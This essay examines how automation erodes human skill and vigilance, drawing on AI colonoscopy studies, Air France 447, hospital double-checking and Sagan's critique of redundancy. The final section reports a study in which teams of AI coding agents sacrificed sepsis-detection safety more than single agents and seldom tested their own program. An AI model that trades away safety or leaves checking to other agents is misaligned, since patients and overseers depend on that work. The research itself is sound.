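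The US Veterans Health Administration gave AI devices for colonoscopy to 42 facilities and compared them with 97 others, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where the devices were available and fell slightly elsewhere. This is strong evidence that the devices help, and the administration decided to buy them for every facility. But the researchers had no record of which colonoscopies used AI, so they could not tell how well the doctors now worked without it. If the 42 facilities had switched the devices off for a few weeks at the end, the other 97 would have served as the comparison group that the Polish study lacked. This comparison will no longer be possible once every facility has the devices.

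An organisation therefore has to look deliberately for lost skill. Occupational Health & Safety's *The Hidden Safety Risk of AI*, an opinion piece in a trade magazine, suggests that managers ask what they would discover if their AI safety systems were unavailable for thirty days. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues, at the bank Santander's AI laboratory, want companies to score each role before automating it, partly on whether people could do the work by hand and how long the company could manage without it. Their examples show how hard this is to reduce to a number. A loan-approval role with no manual fallback scores 0.61 for loss of resilience and passes because it is below their threshold of 0.70. They set the score's weights by agreement among themselves.

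### Which skills can lapse

Not every skill is worth keeping, because practice takes time away from other work. Most people who drive automatic cars can safely forget how to change gear. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the title *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, apply this argument to the Polish results. They describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise spotting growths less because the AI does it reliably, and attend more to other tasks, such as exposing every part of the bowel. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or misleading.

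This is sensible in principle, but van de Sande and colleagues go too far in claiming that the Polish study shows doctors already redirecting their attention this way. That study, by Budzyń and colleagues, did not measure what the doctors did with any attention they saved. The airline pilots used some of the attention they saved to think about things unrelated to the flight.

A practical test is whether anyone will have to use the skill when the machine fails, and how soon. Penttinen, in *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, similarly sees the problem in work that people remain accountable for but no longer understand well enough to take over. AccComp's accountants needed the skill because they were legally responsible for their clients' records, but they had months to relearn it and a supplier to call. The firm could have let most of them forget the details if it had kept a few experts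 and a written list of what the program did. A pilot whose airspeed readings fail has minutes at most and nobody to call, so that skill has to be ready all the time. Operators would waste their time practising manual responses to the reactor faults that Bainbridge thought too fast for anyone to handle.

Some skills must be kept ready even though they may hardly ever be used. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021) points out that soldiers must be prepared for some tasks they may never perform for real in their careers.

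The test is easy to apply when a machine stops, because everyone can see the failure, but harder when the machine keeps running and makes a mistake. A clinic can postpone an appointment if its colonoscopy AI breaks down, but if the AI fails to mark a growth, only an endoscopist who spots the growth unaided while it is still on the screen can correct the error. A manager who considered only breakdowns would wrongly conclude that this skill could lapse.

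## Air France 447 and the paradox of very safe systems

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris lost its airspeed readings over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected and the pilots took over. Four minutes and 23 seconds later the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board. The aircraft was modern and had nothing else wrong with it, and the readings came back within about a minute. Writers on automation often cite flight 447 because it seems to support their whole argument. The autopilot had flown the aircraft for hours, and when it disconnected, the crew misunderstood what was happening, flew badly by hand and failed to correct one another.

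### Amalberti's paradox

In 2001 the safety researcher René Amalberti described a "paradox of almost totally safe systems". Accident rates in the safest industries, such as commercial aviation and nuclear power, seemed to have levelled off at around five disasters per ten million units of activity. Amalberti thought some of the measures that made these industries safe also left them vulnerable. Designers use procedures, checks and automatic controls to keep a system well away from its limits. Its operators rarely come near a limit, so they don't learn to recognise one or recover from it, and their daily work gives them little reason to ask questions. If something unusual pushes the system to its limits, they have almost no experience to draw on.

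The levelling-off is weak evidence for this explanation. Perrow would expect it too, because he thinks some accidents are unavoidable. So would anyone who assumes an industry makes the easiest improvements first.

Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik (2017), in *Cognition, Technology, and Organizational Limits*, used flight 447 to work out how the paradox might operate. They distinguish two kinds of limit. An exogenous limit is a restriction from outside, such as a law of physics, a regulation or a machine that blocks dangerous commands. An endogenous limit is the most that people can do reliably with their skills, knowledge and experience. The same thing can be either kind, depending on the point of view. For example, a budget restricts a project team from outside, but the company that set it uses it to coordinate its own work.

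An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot then has to lower the nose to recover. The flight computers of an A330 normally hold the aircraft short of that angle, even if the pilot pulls the nose up too far. This outside limit is a very good safety feature, but it also means that a pilot may fly for years without coming close to a stall. Oliver and colleagues argue that the limit can therefore reduce pilots' capability, and that it hides the reduction while it stays in place. *Safe limits, mindful organizing and loss of control in commercial aviation* (2019), by the same researchers, extends the argument to mindful organising, suggesting that very safe designs may subtly undermine it.

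### From the autopilot's disconnection to the impact

Marc Dubois, the captain, had almost 11,000 flying hours. His two first officers were David Robert, with about 6,500, and Pierre-Cédric Bonin, with about 2,900. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet towards a belt of storms near the equator. Bonin, who was flying, was uneasy about the weather and repeatedly suggested climbing, but Dubois preferred to wait. At about two in the morning Dubois left to rest and Robert took his seat. The *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, found that Dubois had implicitly made Bonin his deputy before waking Robert, who had far more experience, and had left no instructions for crossing the storms.

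Eight minutes later ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. The flight computers received conflicting speeds and, as their designers intended, disconnected the autopilot. They also switched to a mode called alternate law, which has no stall protection. The aircraft was still flying level. A simulation after the accident showed that if Bonin had left the controls alone, the aircraft would have rolled slowly to the right but kept its altitude.

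Bonin took the controls and overcorrected the roll, so that the aircraft swung from side to side ten times in thirty seconds. He also pulled the nose up into a steep climb. Nobody knows why he kept pulling up. The blocked probes had briefly made his altimeter show a false drop of about 330 feet, which may have prompted his first reaction. The BEA also suggests that he may have been half-consciously making the climb he had wanted earlier, or that he feared the aircraft was going too fast.

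Within about ten seconds both pilots had noticed a problem with the airspeed, but neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, which they had practised in a simulator only months earlier. Robert read out messages from the central display, then saw that they were climbing and told Bonin several times to go down. Bonin agreed and lowered the nose a little, but not enough to stop the climb. On an Airbus each pilot has a small sidestick on his own side of the cockpit, and Robert couldn't easily see what Bonin was doing with his.

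Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The aircraft reached almost 38,000 feet, stalled, and was soon falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up. Dubois returned to the cockpit a minute and a half after the disconnection. The synthetic voice called out "stall" 75 times before the crash, and none of the three men mentioned it.

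The displays made the situation harder to understand. The flight director display kept disappearing and coming back. Oliver and colleagues calculate that it was visible for around two minutes in all and directed the pilots to climb for at least three-quarters of that time. The pilots had not called for the procedure that required them to switch it off.

The stall warning was misleading as well. To prevent false alarms, its designers had made it stop when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots. The aircraft was falling so steeply that the airflow no longer reached the probes properly, and the measured speed dropped below 60 knots. When the pilots lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid again and the warning started, and it stopped when they raised the nose.

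Less than a minute before impact, Bonin remarked that he had been holding the nose fully up for some time. Dubois immediately told him not to climb and Robert told him to go down, but by then the aircraft was too low to recover.

### How well the accident fits the paradox

The accident supports Amalberti's argument in several ways. The two first officers had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at about 10,000 feet and with plenty of warning. Pilots rarely fly by hand at cruising altitude, where small control movements have large effects. If Bonin didn't realise the protection had gone, he may have dismissed the stall warning because he believed an A330 could not stall.

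One detail in the BEA's analysis closely resembles the clogged cooling line in Bainbridge's chemical plant. On a conventional aircraft, a pilot who tries to hold altitude while losing speed has to keep pulling the nose up, so he can feel through the controls that a stall is approaching, without looking for signs of it. In alternate law, the A330 removes this signal by making the correction itself. It can slow down until it stalls without any movement of the sidestick, and the BEA thinks this may have helped to hide the stall from Bonin.

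It is less clear that the crew had lost any skills. Nobody had tested them before the accident, and Bonin may never have learned to fly an airliner by hand at that height. France 24's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026) quotes Pascal Weil, who represented Air France at the trial, as saying the company could have provided high-altitude training but "sincerely believed it was unnecessary". This still fits the paradox, since effective protection makes such training look like a waste of money, but a company can teach a missing skill whether or not it uses an autopilot.

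Dubois is an awkward case for the paradox. He had qualified on many light aircraft and on the Caravelle, an old French jet, and his simulator training for the Airbus A300, around 1990, included a stall at 33,000 feet. He therefore had much of the experience that automation supposedly denies to younger pilots, yet he did not recognise the stall either. This is only weak evidence against Amalberti, because Dubois missed the start of the emergency and entered the cockpit just as the speed readings failed again and the stall warning stopped.

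The most serious difficulty with the automation explanation is that other crews had been through almost the same thing and landed safely. The BEA studied earlier cases in which A330s and A340s lost their airspeed readings in cruise. Almost all the crews who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant, and none carried out the emergency manoeuvre. Automation may well explain why so many crews misread the situation, but it can't by itself explain why only this one lost control. Much of the difference was due to Bonin's large control inputs, which the BEA attributes partly to surprise and to the worry about the storms that Dubois had left him with.

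The pilots of flight 447 do not resemble the complacent participants in the gauge-monitoring experiments. Bonin had been worrying aloud for half an hour before the autopilot disconnected, and afterwards both first officers were working frantically. They had too many signals, most of them unhelpful, and an altitude alert was sounding for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began.

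### Who knew what in the cockpit

In *Pilot error versus sociotechnical systems failure*, Salmon, Walker and Stanton (2016) object to asking how the pilots lost situation awareness. They argue that the system of crew, cockpit and aircraft lost it, rather than the crew alone. They call this approach distributed situation awareness.

The BEA's findings give this some support. The flight control computers compare the measured speeds to detect blocked probes. They detected the problem almost at once, rejected the readings and changed the way the aircraft responded to the controls. The central display then listed the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but did not show the diagnosis the pilots needed, that the speeds were unreliable. It showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have encouraged the pilots to worry about flying too fast.

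Similarly, Bonin knew that he was holding the nose up, while Robert and Dubois knew that the aircraft was falling. Once Bonin told them what he was doing, they understood within seconds. A dozen people on the aircraft carriers could hear each arresting-gear setting, but in the A330 Bonin's nose-up input, the most important action in the cockpit, was almost invisible to the pilot whose job was to check it.

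The idea that an aircraft can lose awareness is odd if taken literally, and it is open to Dekker and Hollnagel's objection that a new name for a failure does not explain it. It is useful in practice because investigators who apply it have to trace where each piece of information was and who needed it. It also weakens the case against automation in general. An A330 with the same autopilot, a plain message about unreliable airspeed and sidesticks that let each pilot see or feel the other's inputs would be just as automated, but its crew would have had a better chance.

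### Nine reports in ten months

Other crews had already had trouble with these probes. Between May 2008 and March 2009, Air France captains alone reported nine cases in which icing had made airspeed readings unreliable on A330s and A340s. In two of the reports, captains noted how destabilising these events could be because they were so hard to diagnose. Air France raised the problem with Airbus in July 2008, and the two companies discussed it with Thales, which made the probes. Airbus advised pilots to avoid icing, follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed and not be taken by surprise.

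Evidence accumulated that a newer probe resisted ice better. In April 2009 Air France decided to fit it to all its long-haul A330s and A340s as soon as it could get the parts. The first batch arrived six days before the accident, and flight 447 still had the old probes.

The captains reported the problem with the probes, and the airline and the manufacturer worked on it for most of a year. They took their time because they thought they already had a safeguard in the procedure that crews would follow if the probes iced up, and in the known cases no aircraft had strayed seriously from its path.

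The nine safe outcomes reported by Air France's own captains could not show that the crew was a dependable last defence. If one such event in ten ended in a crash, an airline would still have about a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of seeing nine in a row end safely. Safe flights at other airlines added to the evidence that crews were dependable.

The reports also showed that crews were not using the procedure. According to the BEA, the companies and the authorities concentrated on the technical fault and never analysed this repeated failure before the accident, although the procedure was their reason for thinking the risk was under control. Crews were badly placed to point out the problem, because a captain who has landed safely is likely to report that the airspeed indication failed but may not think to mention a checklist that he didn't seem to need. The BEA adds that imprecise reports often meant there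 was no cockpit recording to consult, and that the French aviation authority received so many reports, of such varying severity, that it struggled to pick out the important ones.

Levinthal and Rerup identified much the same problem in the advice to learn from failure. Each of the nine events could be read as a near-disaster or as proof that the safeguards worked, and people with a good safety record had strong reason to choose the second reading.

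Cockpit automation explains little of this delay. Managers and engineers were slow to see what the ordinary reports on their desks meant, just as the dispatcher's office was slow at Cerro Grande. At most, Amalberti's paradox may apply to the managers as well as the pilots, because a long run of safe flights gave them little practice in treating a small fault as urgent. Half of the story of flight 447 is therefore about an organisation that was not mindful enough, for reasons that would probably have existed in a less automated airline.

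### The French courts

The French courts took almost seventeen years to reach their latest ruling on who was to blame. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but in 2021 the Paris appeal court sent Air France and Airbus to trial. In April 2023 a lower court acquitted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. It found that they had been imprudent in some respects, but that there was "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Prosecutors had asked for the charges to be dropped, but they appealed ten days after the acquittal.

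On 21 May 2026, after a trial of eight weeks, the appeal court convicted both companies. According to the key points published by the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026), it fined each of them €225,000, the maximum. Its list of their faults, *Les fautes retenues* (2026), covers much of the same ground as the BEA's findings:

| Company | Faults the court found |
|---|---|
| Airbus | Showed pilots no message explaining where the failure came from |
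| Airbus | Did not introduce a procedure for recovering from a stall before the accident |
| Airbus | Classed the failure as "major" and not "hazardous", which held up action by the European regulator |
| Airbus | Was late in informing the airlines |
| Air France | Did not train crews properly for this situation |
| Air France | Made too little use of its crews' reports from 2008 and 2009 |

The court held that each fault had certainly, though indirectly, contributed to the deaths, and it rejected the defence that the pilots' mistakes alone had caused the accident. France 24 reports that the court called the companies "solely and entirely responsible". The pilots' union SNPL welcomed the ruling in *Crash du vol AF447*.

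The ruling may not be final. Airbus announced the same day, in *AF447 Flight* (2026), that it would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, and Air France said it would also appeal.

Although a criminal court decides legal responsibility rather than measuring what automation does to pilots, its findings bear on premise 4, the claim that no other arrangement can compensate for what automation takes away. The court thought that a clear message or a stall recovery procedure would have allowed the crew to react properly, and neither would have required changing the autopilot. If so, the companies could have compensated for what automation took away. Nobody can be sure, since the crew did not use the airspeed procedure they had. The court relied on experts who considered the aircraft still recoverable at 35,000 feet, whereas the BEA wrote that once it had fallen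 a little further, only an exceptionally decisive crew might have saved it.

### What automation has done for flying as a whole

One crash cannot show whether automation makes flying more dangerous, because investigators do not examine the flights that automation saved. Oliver and colleagues say that modern cockpits have contributed significantly to the fall in accidents over recent decades. They are concerned with loss of control, the category that includes the flight 447 crash. The International Air Transport Association (IATA) attributed 43% of the deaths in airline accidents between 2010 and 2014 to loss of control, and found that such accidents had not declined as most other kinds had.

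This is a reasonable cause for worry, but the percentage can mislead. If automation prevents many crashes of other kinds, those it doesn't prevent will make up a larger share of the total even if they become no more common. IATA's finding that loss of control has not declined is stronger evidence, though it doesn't show how many of those accidents involved pilots who had lost skill or understanding because of automation.

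Some evidence also suggests that automation can help a crew think together. In *Safe work practice*, Wahl, Evjemo and Lind (2023) interviewed fifteen Norwegian airline pilots about how they use it. The pilots said they choose the level of automation during the flight, according to the weather, the traffic and how tired both pilots are. One first officer said that on a short winter flight in bad weather, the crew engaged the autopilot as soon as they could so that they could plan and divide up the work. If one pilot flies by hand, the other has to take on more tasks and monitor more closely. One captain preferred to avoid this after a fourteen-hour day and to keep some capacity free for an emergency.

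The same pilots also described what Bainbridge feared. One crew aborted a landing with the autopilot on, could not at first tell what the aircraft was doing, and felt as if they were suddenly sitting "several rows back". A captain admitted checking entries less carefully on familiar routes. Some less experienced pilots were reluctant to fly by hand because it made extra work for the colleague beside them. If this is common, pilots may lose practice partly out of politeness, even at an airline that allows plenty of manual flying.

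These are pilots' accounts of their own work, and fifteen interviews can't show how often automation helps or harms. The interviews do suggest why flight 447 was so difficult. The Norwegian pilots benefited from automation largely because they decided when to use it and had agreed who would do what. Bonin and Robert didn't choose when the autopilot stopped, and had to divide the work while the aircraft was already climbing.

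### Counting the errors that nobody catches

An example with invented figures shows how these effects combine. Suppose people doing a task by hand make one error in 1,000 operations, and they or their colleagues catch 90% of the errors. A machine that takes over the task makes one error in 10,000 operations, but the people supervising it catch 40%. The last row shows a less reliable machine.

| Per 100,000 operations | Errors | Caught | Uncaught |
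|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, 1 error in 1,000, 90% caught | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Machine, 1 error in 10,000, 40% caught | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Machine, 1 error in 6,000, 40% caught | about 17 | about 7 | 10 |

The people supervising the first machine are much worse at catching errors, but the organisation is still safer, with six uncaught errors instead of ten. Critics of automation can therefore be right that supervision has deteriorated, and its supporters can be right that the machine was worth buying.

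The number of uncaught errors is the error rate multiplied by the share that people miss. People working by hand miss 10% and those supervising the machine miss 60%, six times as much. The organisation therefore gains only if the machine makes fewer than one-sixth as many errors as people do. At exactly one-sixth, as in the last row, there is no gain. A manager who bought a machine because it made only a fifth as many errors would believe that safety had improved, but uncaught errors would have risen from ten to twelve.

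The example treats all errors as equally harmful, which may be unfair to the manual method. If an uncaught machine error did twice as much damage on average as an ordinary one, perhaps because the machine repeated it everywhere before anyone noticed, six machine errors would do more damage than ten ordinary ones.

Amalberti's paradox concerns the "Caught" column. People working by hand catch 90 errors in every 100,000 operations, while those supervising the first machine catch four. If people stay good at catching errors by doing it, the share they catch under this machine, 40%, will probably fall further. Even if they caught none, ten errors would go uncaught, the same number as before the machine. A complete loss of human vigilance therefore need not make work with a sufficiently reliable machine less safe than work by hand, as long as the machine's errors are no worse than the ones they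 replace.

The calculation covers autopilot errors that nobody catches, so it leaves out emergencies like flight 447. On that flight the autopilot disconnected, as its designers intended, and a pilot then made the fatal error while flying by hand. To include such cases, an airline would have to know how often the autopilot disconnects itself and how often the crew then copes. In the spring of 2009 Air France had nine reports it could have used to estimate this, but nobody was using them for that purpose.

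## Shared checking, and relying on someone else to be attentive

Organisations that can't rely on one person's attention often add another person. Premise 4, that no arrangement compensates for the loss, would be false if extra checkers reliably caught what a less attentive supervisor missed. Hospitals are a good place to test this, because staff check medicines many times a day and researchers can watch them. In *A national survey of inpatient medication systems in English NHS hospitals*, 97% of the hospitals that answered reported requiring a double check before a nurse gave injected chemotherapy, and 83% reported requiring one for children's doses.

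### A prescription's path through a large hospital

In *Walking the line*, Lichtner, Karanasios and Iannacci (2023) studied a British teaching hospital with about 2,500 beds while it was replacing paper drug charts with an electronic system. They carried out 34 interviews and 103 hours of observation between February and September 2016. They followed medicines from the pharmacy stores to the bedside and asked staff to think aloud while using the screens. They used Langer's concept of mindfulness, and in practice looked for clinicians who questioned the information on the screen.

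A doctor prescribes a medicine on the system. A pharmacist reviews the prescription, pharmacy staff dispense the medicine, and a nurse checks it again before giving it to the patient, so several people have a chance to catch a mistake. One pharmacist, reviewing a patient's take-home medicines, stopped at a prescription for the painkiller tramadol that a program checking only the dose would have passed. The pharmacist explained that the prescription wasn't wrong, but staff normally used codeine because tramadol is a controlled drug and harder for patients to get outside the hospital.

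Lichtner and colleagues found five influences on whether staff asked such questions, and each could work in either direction:

| Influence | Staff question more when | Staff question less when |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Alerts appear and missed doses are visible | The system offers ready-made orders |
| Task design | The review includes the patient's notes and blood tests | The review covers only the prescription |
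| Distribution of work | Each profession looks for different things | They expect a colleague to do the checking |
| Experience | They know where the system fails | They are new and don't know its limits |
| Situation | The patient is at high risk | They are in a hurry |

The technology had opposite effects within the same system. On a paper chart, a nurse could write "not available" for dose after dose without ordering more, and hardly anyone would see it. On the electronic record, the run of missed doses was obvious to everyone. Doctors also got a warning if they prescribed a drug the patient was allergic to, though clinicians ignore many alerts.

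But the system also offered templates with the order already filled in, and a pharmacist who worked on it thought that some clinicians assumed an order was fine "if the system lets me do it". Managers put up posters reminding staff that the system did not replace clinical decisions. They described getting people to understand this as "a bit of a battle", which suggests the posters weren't enough.

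### Two depths of review

The hospital's pharmacists reviewed prescriptions at two levels. At level 1, a pharmacist read the prescription, looked for dangerous items or drugs that interact badly, and otherwise accepted it as written. At level 2, the pharmacist also read the patient's notes and test results, and sometimes talked to the patient. Nobody had time to do level 2 for everyone, so pharmacists chose patients according to their risk and what the pharmacist or a colleague had checked recently. One pharmacist said that, when short of time, they would see the patients whose prescriptions had question marks and leave those with ticks, unless the patient was recorded as high risk in the handover notes.

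A nurse manager suspected that most nurses on a medication round now went down the screen "with only one eye on the drugs", looking for what was due. Nurses knew that pharmacists were going round more than ever, so they could feel safe being less rigorous. This is quite reasonable for any one nurse, since the pharmacist knows more about drugs. But if the pharmacist did only a level 1 review because the patient seemed routine, then the pharmacist has not looked at the patient, the nurse has not questioned the drug, and nobody has checked whether the drug suits the patient that day.

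This was one manager's suspicion about other people, and most of those interviewed worked in pharmacy. Lichtner and colleagues also didn't count errors, so they can explain how reliance on a colleague could arise but not how much harm it does. They point out that unquestioning use is harmless as long as the order is correct, but they worry that it becomes a habit. A doctor who picks the first drug on a list and happens to be right may pick it again for a patient it harms.

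### What a second check adds

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on children's wards. The nurses nearly always double-checked when the rules required it. According to *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review that cites these observations, only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. Most were "primed", meaning that what the first nurse said or did influenced the second. Primed checks did not significantly reduce errors compared with one nurse checking alone.

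One reason nurses prime one another is that a dose that hasn't changed since the last check is nearly always still right. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnography of children's wards, a nurse asked why she should repeat the whole process for a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

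*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* reports that errors were less likely and less serious when nurses double-checked although the rules did not require it. Nurses who volunteer for extra checks may simply be more careful, so this finding does not show that a voluntary check works because the nurse wants to know the answer. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) reviewed the research in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* and found too little evidence that two checkers do better than one. They also noted that most comparisons did not establish whether the checks were independent, so there have been few fair tests of independent checking on the wards.

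In a laboratory study, *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) simulated the reading of mammograms, which two radiologists often examine in turn. Participants searched 320 noisy images for a letter E that appeared in only 36 of them. People working alone found 40% of the targets. When two people searched in turn and the second could not see the first one's marks, they found 71% between them. Two independent people who each found 40% would be expected to find 64% between them, so knowing that someone else was also searching did not lower these pairs' detection rate.

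In another experiment, the second person saw marks that supposedly came from a partner. The marks were always correct until the last quarter of the images, when they stopped appearing. Second searchers spent 7.0 seconds on each image, first searchers spent 8.9, and people working alone spent 7.6. Much of the gap between first and second searchers may therefore come from first searchers trying harder because a colleague would see their work, rather than from second searchers slacking. In the last quarter, pairs still found about six of the nine targets, compared with about three for people working alone.

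People can monitor a machine less closely when they share the task with a partner. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants cross-checked an automated process while doing other tasks. Those who had a partner and expected to be judged only as a pair each checked less and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Together, the two partners did no better than one person working alone.

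When participants expected individual feedback, however, they checked about as much as people working alone, and the pairs did better than single supervisors. This is encouraging, because the remedy takes little effort and the task is closer to control-room work than reading images is. A real plant may have too few failures for useful feedback on how many its operators caught, but a manager could tell operators how often they checked.

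### Whether unreliable systems keep people alert

Nurses can rely on the screen and the pharmacist because both are usually right. In a 2006 passage that Lichtner and colleagues quote, the information systems researchers Butler and Gray suggested that "in the extreme" an unreliable system could improve people's performance, by encouraging them to consult several sources and examine the data critically. They were also wary of systems that are too easy to use. Such a system can "mask unexpected variation" by presenting results from a single point of view, as Lichtner and Westbrook (2019) summarise the argument in *Applied Interdisciplinary Theory in Health Informatics*.

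Some evidence supports this. Cymek describes an earlier experiment in which people checked a document for errors after somebody else had done so. The second checker spent less time and missed more errors when the first was highly reliable, but not when the first was less reliable. In another study, some participants heard that their partner was a highly experienced inspector, but the partner found only 66% of the flaws. These participants searched as successfully as those who had heard nothing about their partner's experience, presumably because they could see the partner's misses.

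In the complacency experiments of the early 1990s, people were no more alert when a program was consistently poor than when it was consistently good. They were more alert only when its reliability changed. This counts against the simple claim that frequent failures keep people attentive. If Butler and Gray are right that unreliable systems do so, it may be because those systems are unpredictable, rather than because they fail often.

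Lichtner and colleagues add that people can learn from a system's failures only if they have encountered them. At the hospital they studied, when staff dispensed a medicine again by double-clicking the earlier entry, the label lacked the usual warnings. Experienced staff knew to look out for this, but newcomers often just double-clicked. An unreliable system may therefore make experienced staff more careful while newcomers remain at risk of missing its errors.

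Even if a less reliable machine makes its supervisors more alert, they have to become much more alert before fewer errors get through. In the earlier invented example, a machine made ten errors in 100,000 operations, and its supervisors missed six. If a worse machine made 100 errors in the same number of operations, its supervisors would have to catch more than 94% of them to miss fewer than six. Even the people working by hand in that example caught only 90%.

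So Butler and Gray's claim works better as a warning about good systems than as an argument for bad ones. In the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), David Bates of Harvard raises the same concern about medicine, fearing that people will oversee AI less closely as it becomes more accurate. Organisations can sometimes add artificial failures for people to find. Airport X-ray machines, for instance, insert pictures of threats into the images that screeners check.

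### Sagan's objection to redundancy

In engineering, redundancy means using several components or people for the same job. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials wanted to increase redundancy at nuclear sites by adding guards. Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the sites less secure.

One of Sagan's reasons is common-mode error, in which a single cause makes all the safeguards fail at once. The DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic lines in case one failed, but all three ran through the same part of the fuselage, and an accident that destroyed that part cut them all. Sagan also describes social shirking, in which people do less because they expect others to do the work, and overcompensation, in which an organisation feels safer and so takes more risks. Air France and Airbus may have done something like the latter before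 flight 447, when they did not hurry to deal with the faulty probes because they believed crews had a procedure to fall back on.

Bunn's *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* adds other ways that more guards could backfire, such as by weakening guards' belief that they are valued members of a team. Interviews with guards gave some evidence that the effects Bunn described occurred at some American nuclear plants after 2001. Bunn's arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, as Sagan acknowledged of his own, and Bunn did not conclude that extra guards are useless.

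Formal models support the logic of the objection. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system as it gained guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. *Redundancy and Reliability* uses an economic model to show that a team can become less reliable as it grows if each member leaves enough of the effort to the others. Neither model shows how often this happens, because that depends on how much people relax, which the modeller has to assume.

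### How much three checkers miss

Suppose three people check the same work and each catches 90% of errors. If their misses are independent, all three will miss about one error in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If each of them relaxes and catches only 60%, all three will miss about 64 in 1,000 (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), so the group misses 64 times as many errors even though each person's catch rate fell by only a third.

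Sixty-four is fewer than the 100 that one careful person would miss alone. Lichtner and colleagues write that clinicians who stop questioning the screen are "nullifying" the repeated checks, which is too strong on these figures. Three people do worse than one careful person only if each catches less than about 54%, and two people only if each catches less than about 68%. Shirking on that scale is possible, but Sagan's objection that extra checkers can do net harm in this way holds only if it occurs.

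The calculation also assumes that an error one person misses is no harder than average for the others. Colleagues with the same training, looking at the same screen, are likely to miss the same things. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 errors are invisible to all three, while each person's overall rate stays the same:

| Three checkers | Missed by all three, per 1,000 errors |
|---|---|
| Each catches 90%, independently | 1 |
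| Each catches 90%, but 20 errors are invisible to all | about 21 |
| Each catches 60%, independently | 64 |
| Each catches 60%, but 20 errors are invisible to all | about 77 |

The shared blind spot harms the careful team most, raising the number of errors it misses from one to about 21. The team needs a checker who looks at different evidence, because 20 of those errors would still get through if the existing checkers were more careful or if a fourth checker had the same blind spot.

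An overdose in San Francisco in 2013 shows how several checks can miss the same error. A 16-year-old boy was supposed to get one antibiotic tablet. As EyeWorld recounts, the ordering system's default unit was milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and the order came out at 38½ tablets. A doctor received an alert, assumed it was another pointless one and dismissed it. The hospital's robot then collected the tablets. A hospital pharmacist quoted on the blog Rough Type said that technicians merely sorted what the robot sent and put it in a bin, so the robot had replaced a person who might have questioned the number while counting the tablets.

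The nurse, Brooke Levitt, did wonder about the dose. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, and instead scanned the barcode on the first tablet. The scanner confirmed the dose, but it could only compare the tablets with the order, and the order was wrong. The robot had the same limitation, so the two checks together gave almost no protection against this kind of error. The best evidence that something was wrong was the number of tablets, which filled half a cup. Levitt noticed this, but she accepted the scanner's confirmation and gave the boy the tablets.

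For premise 4, the arithmetic suggests that extra people can make up for lost vigilance. In the invented example from the last section, it would take five independent supervisors, each catching 40% of errors, to get back to the 90% that people caught by hand. But a company that automated to save labour is unlikely to hire them.

### Teams of AI agents

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps, and companies now often run them in teams. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) used five of Anthropic's Claude models to test whether a team is as careful as a single agent running on the same model. Each team had eight coders and a project manager that divided up the work.

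In one task the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. The experimenters had made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice. In the other task they wrote a program to recommend news articles, where avoiding misinformation similarly conflicted with attracting views.

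Teams usually gave up more safety than single agents did. On the sepsis task, a team running on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, wrote a program whose detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's program. But the same model had the smallest gap on the news task, at 3 points, so an operator could not have predicted one result from the other.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent ran the finished program on real data, saw that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than the single agent. Controlling for these three behaviours shrank the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task by 84%, from 24 points to 4. On the news task it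 shrank the advantage by only 16%, a reduction that was not statistically significant. This suggests that diffusion of responsibility explains much of the sepsis gap and perhaps little of the news gap. Even the sepsis result does not prove cause, because the experimenters observed these behaviours and did not assign them.

Having the coders review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program did not reliably help either. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. Results were better still when the manager also wrote a document setting out the safety requirements.

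| Arrangement | Sepsis: gain over ordinary team | News: gain over ordinary team |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 12 points |
| Team with group chat | 13 points* | 4 points |
| Team with safety lead | 26 points | 2 points* |
| Team with safety document | 15 points | 5 points |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 points | 9 points |

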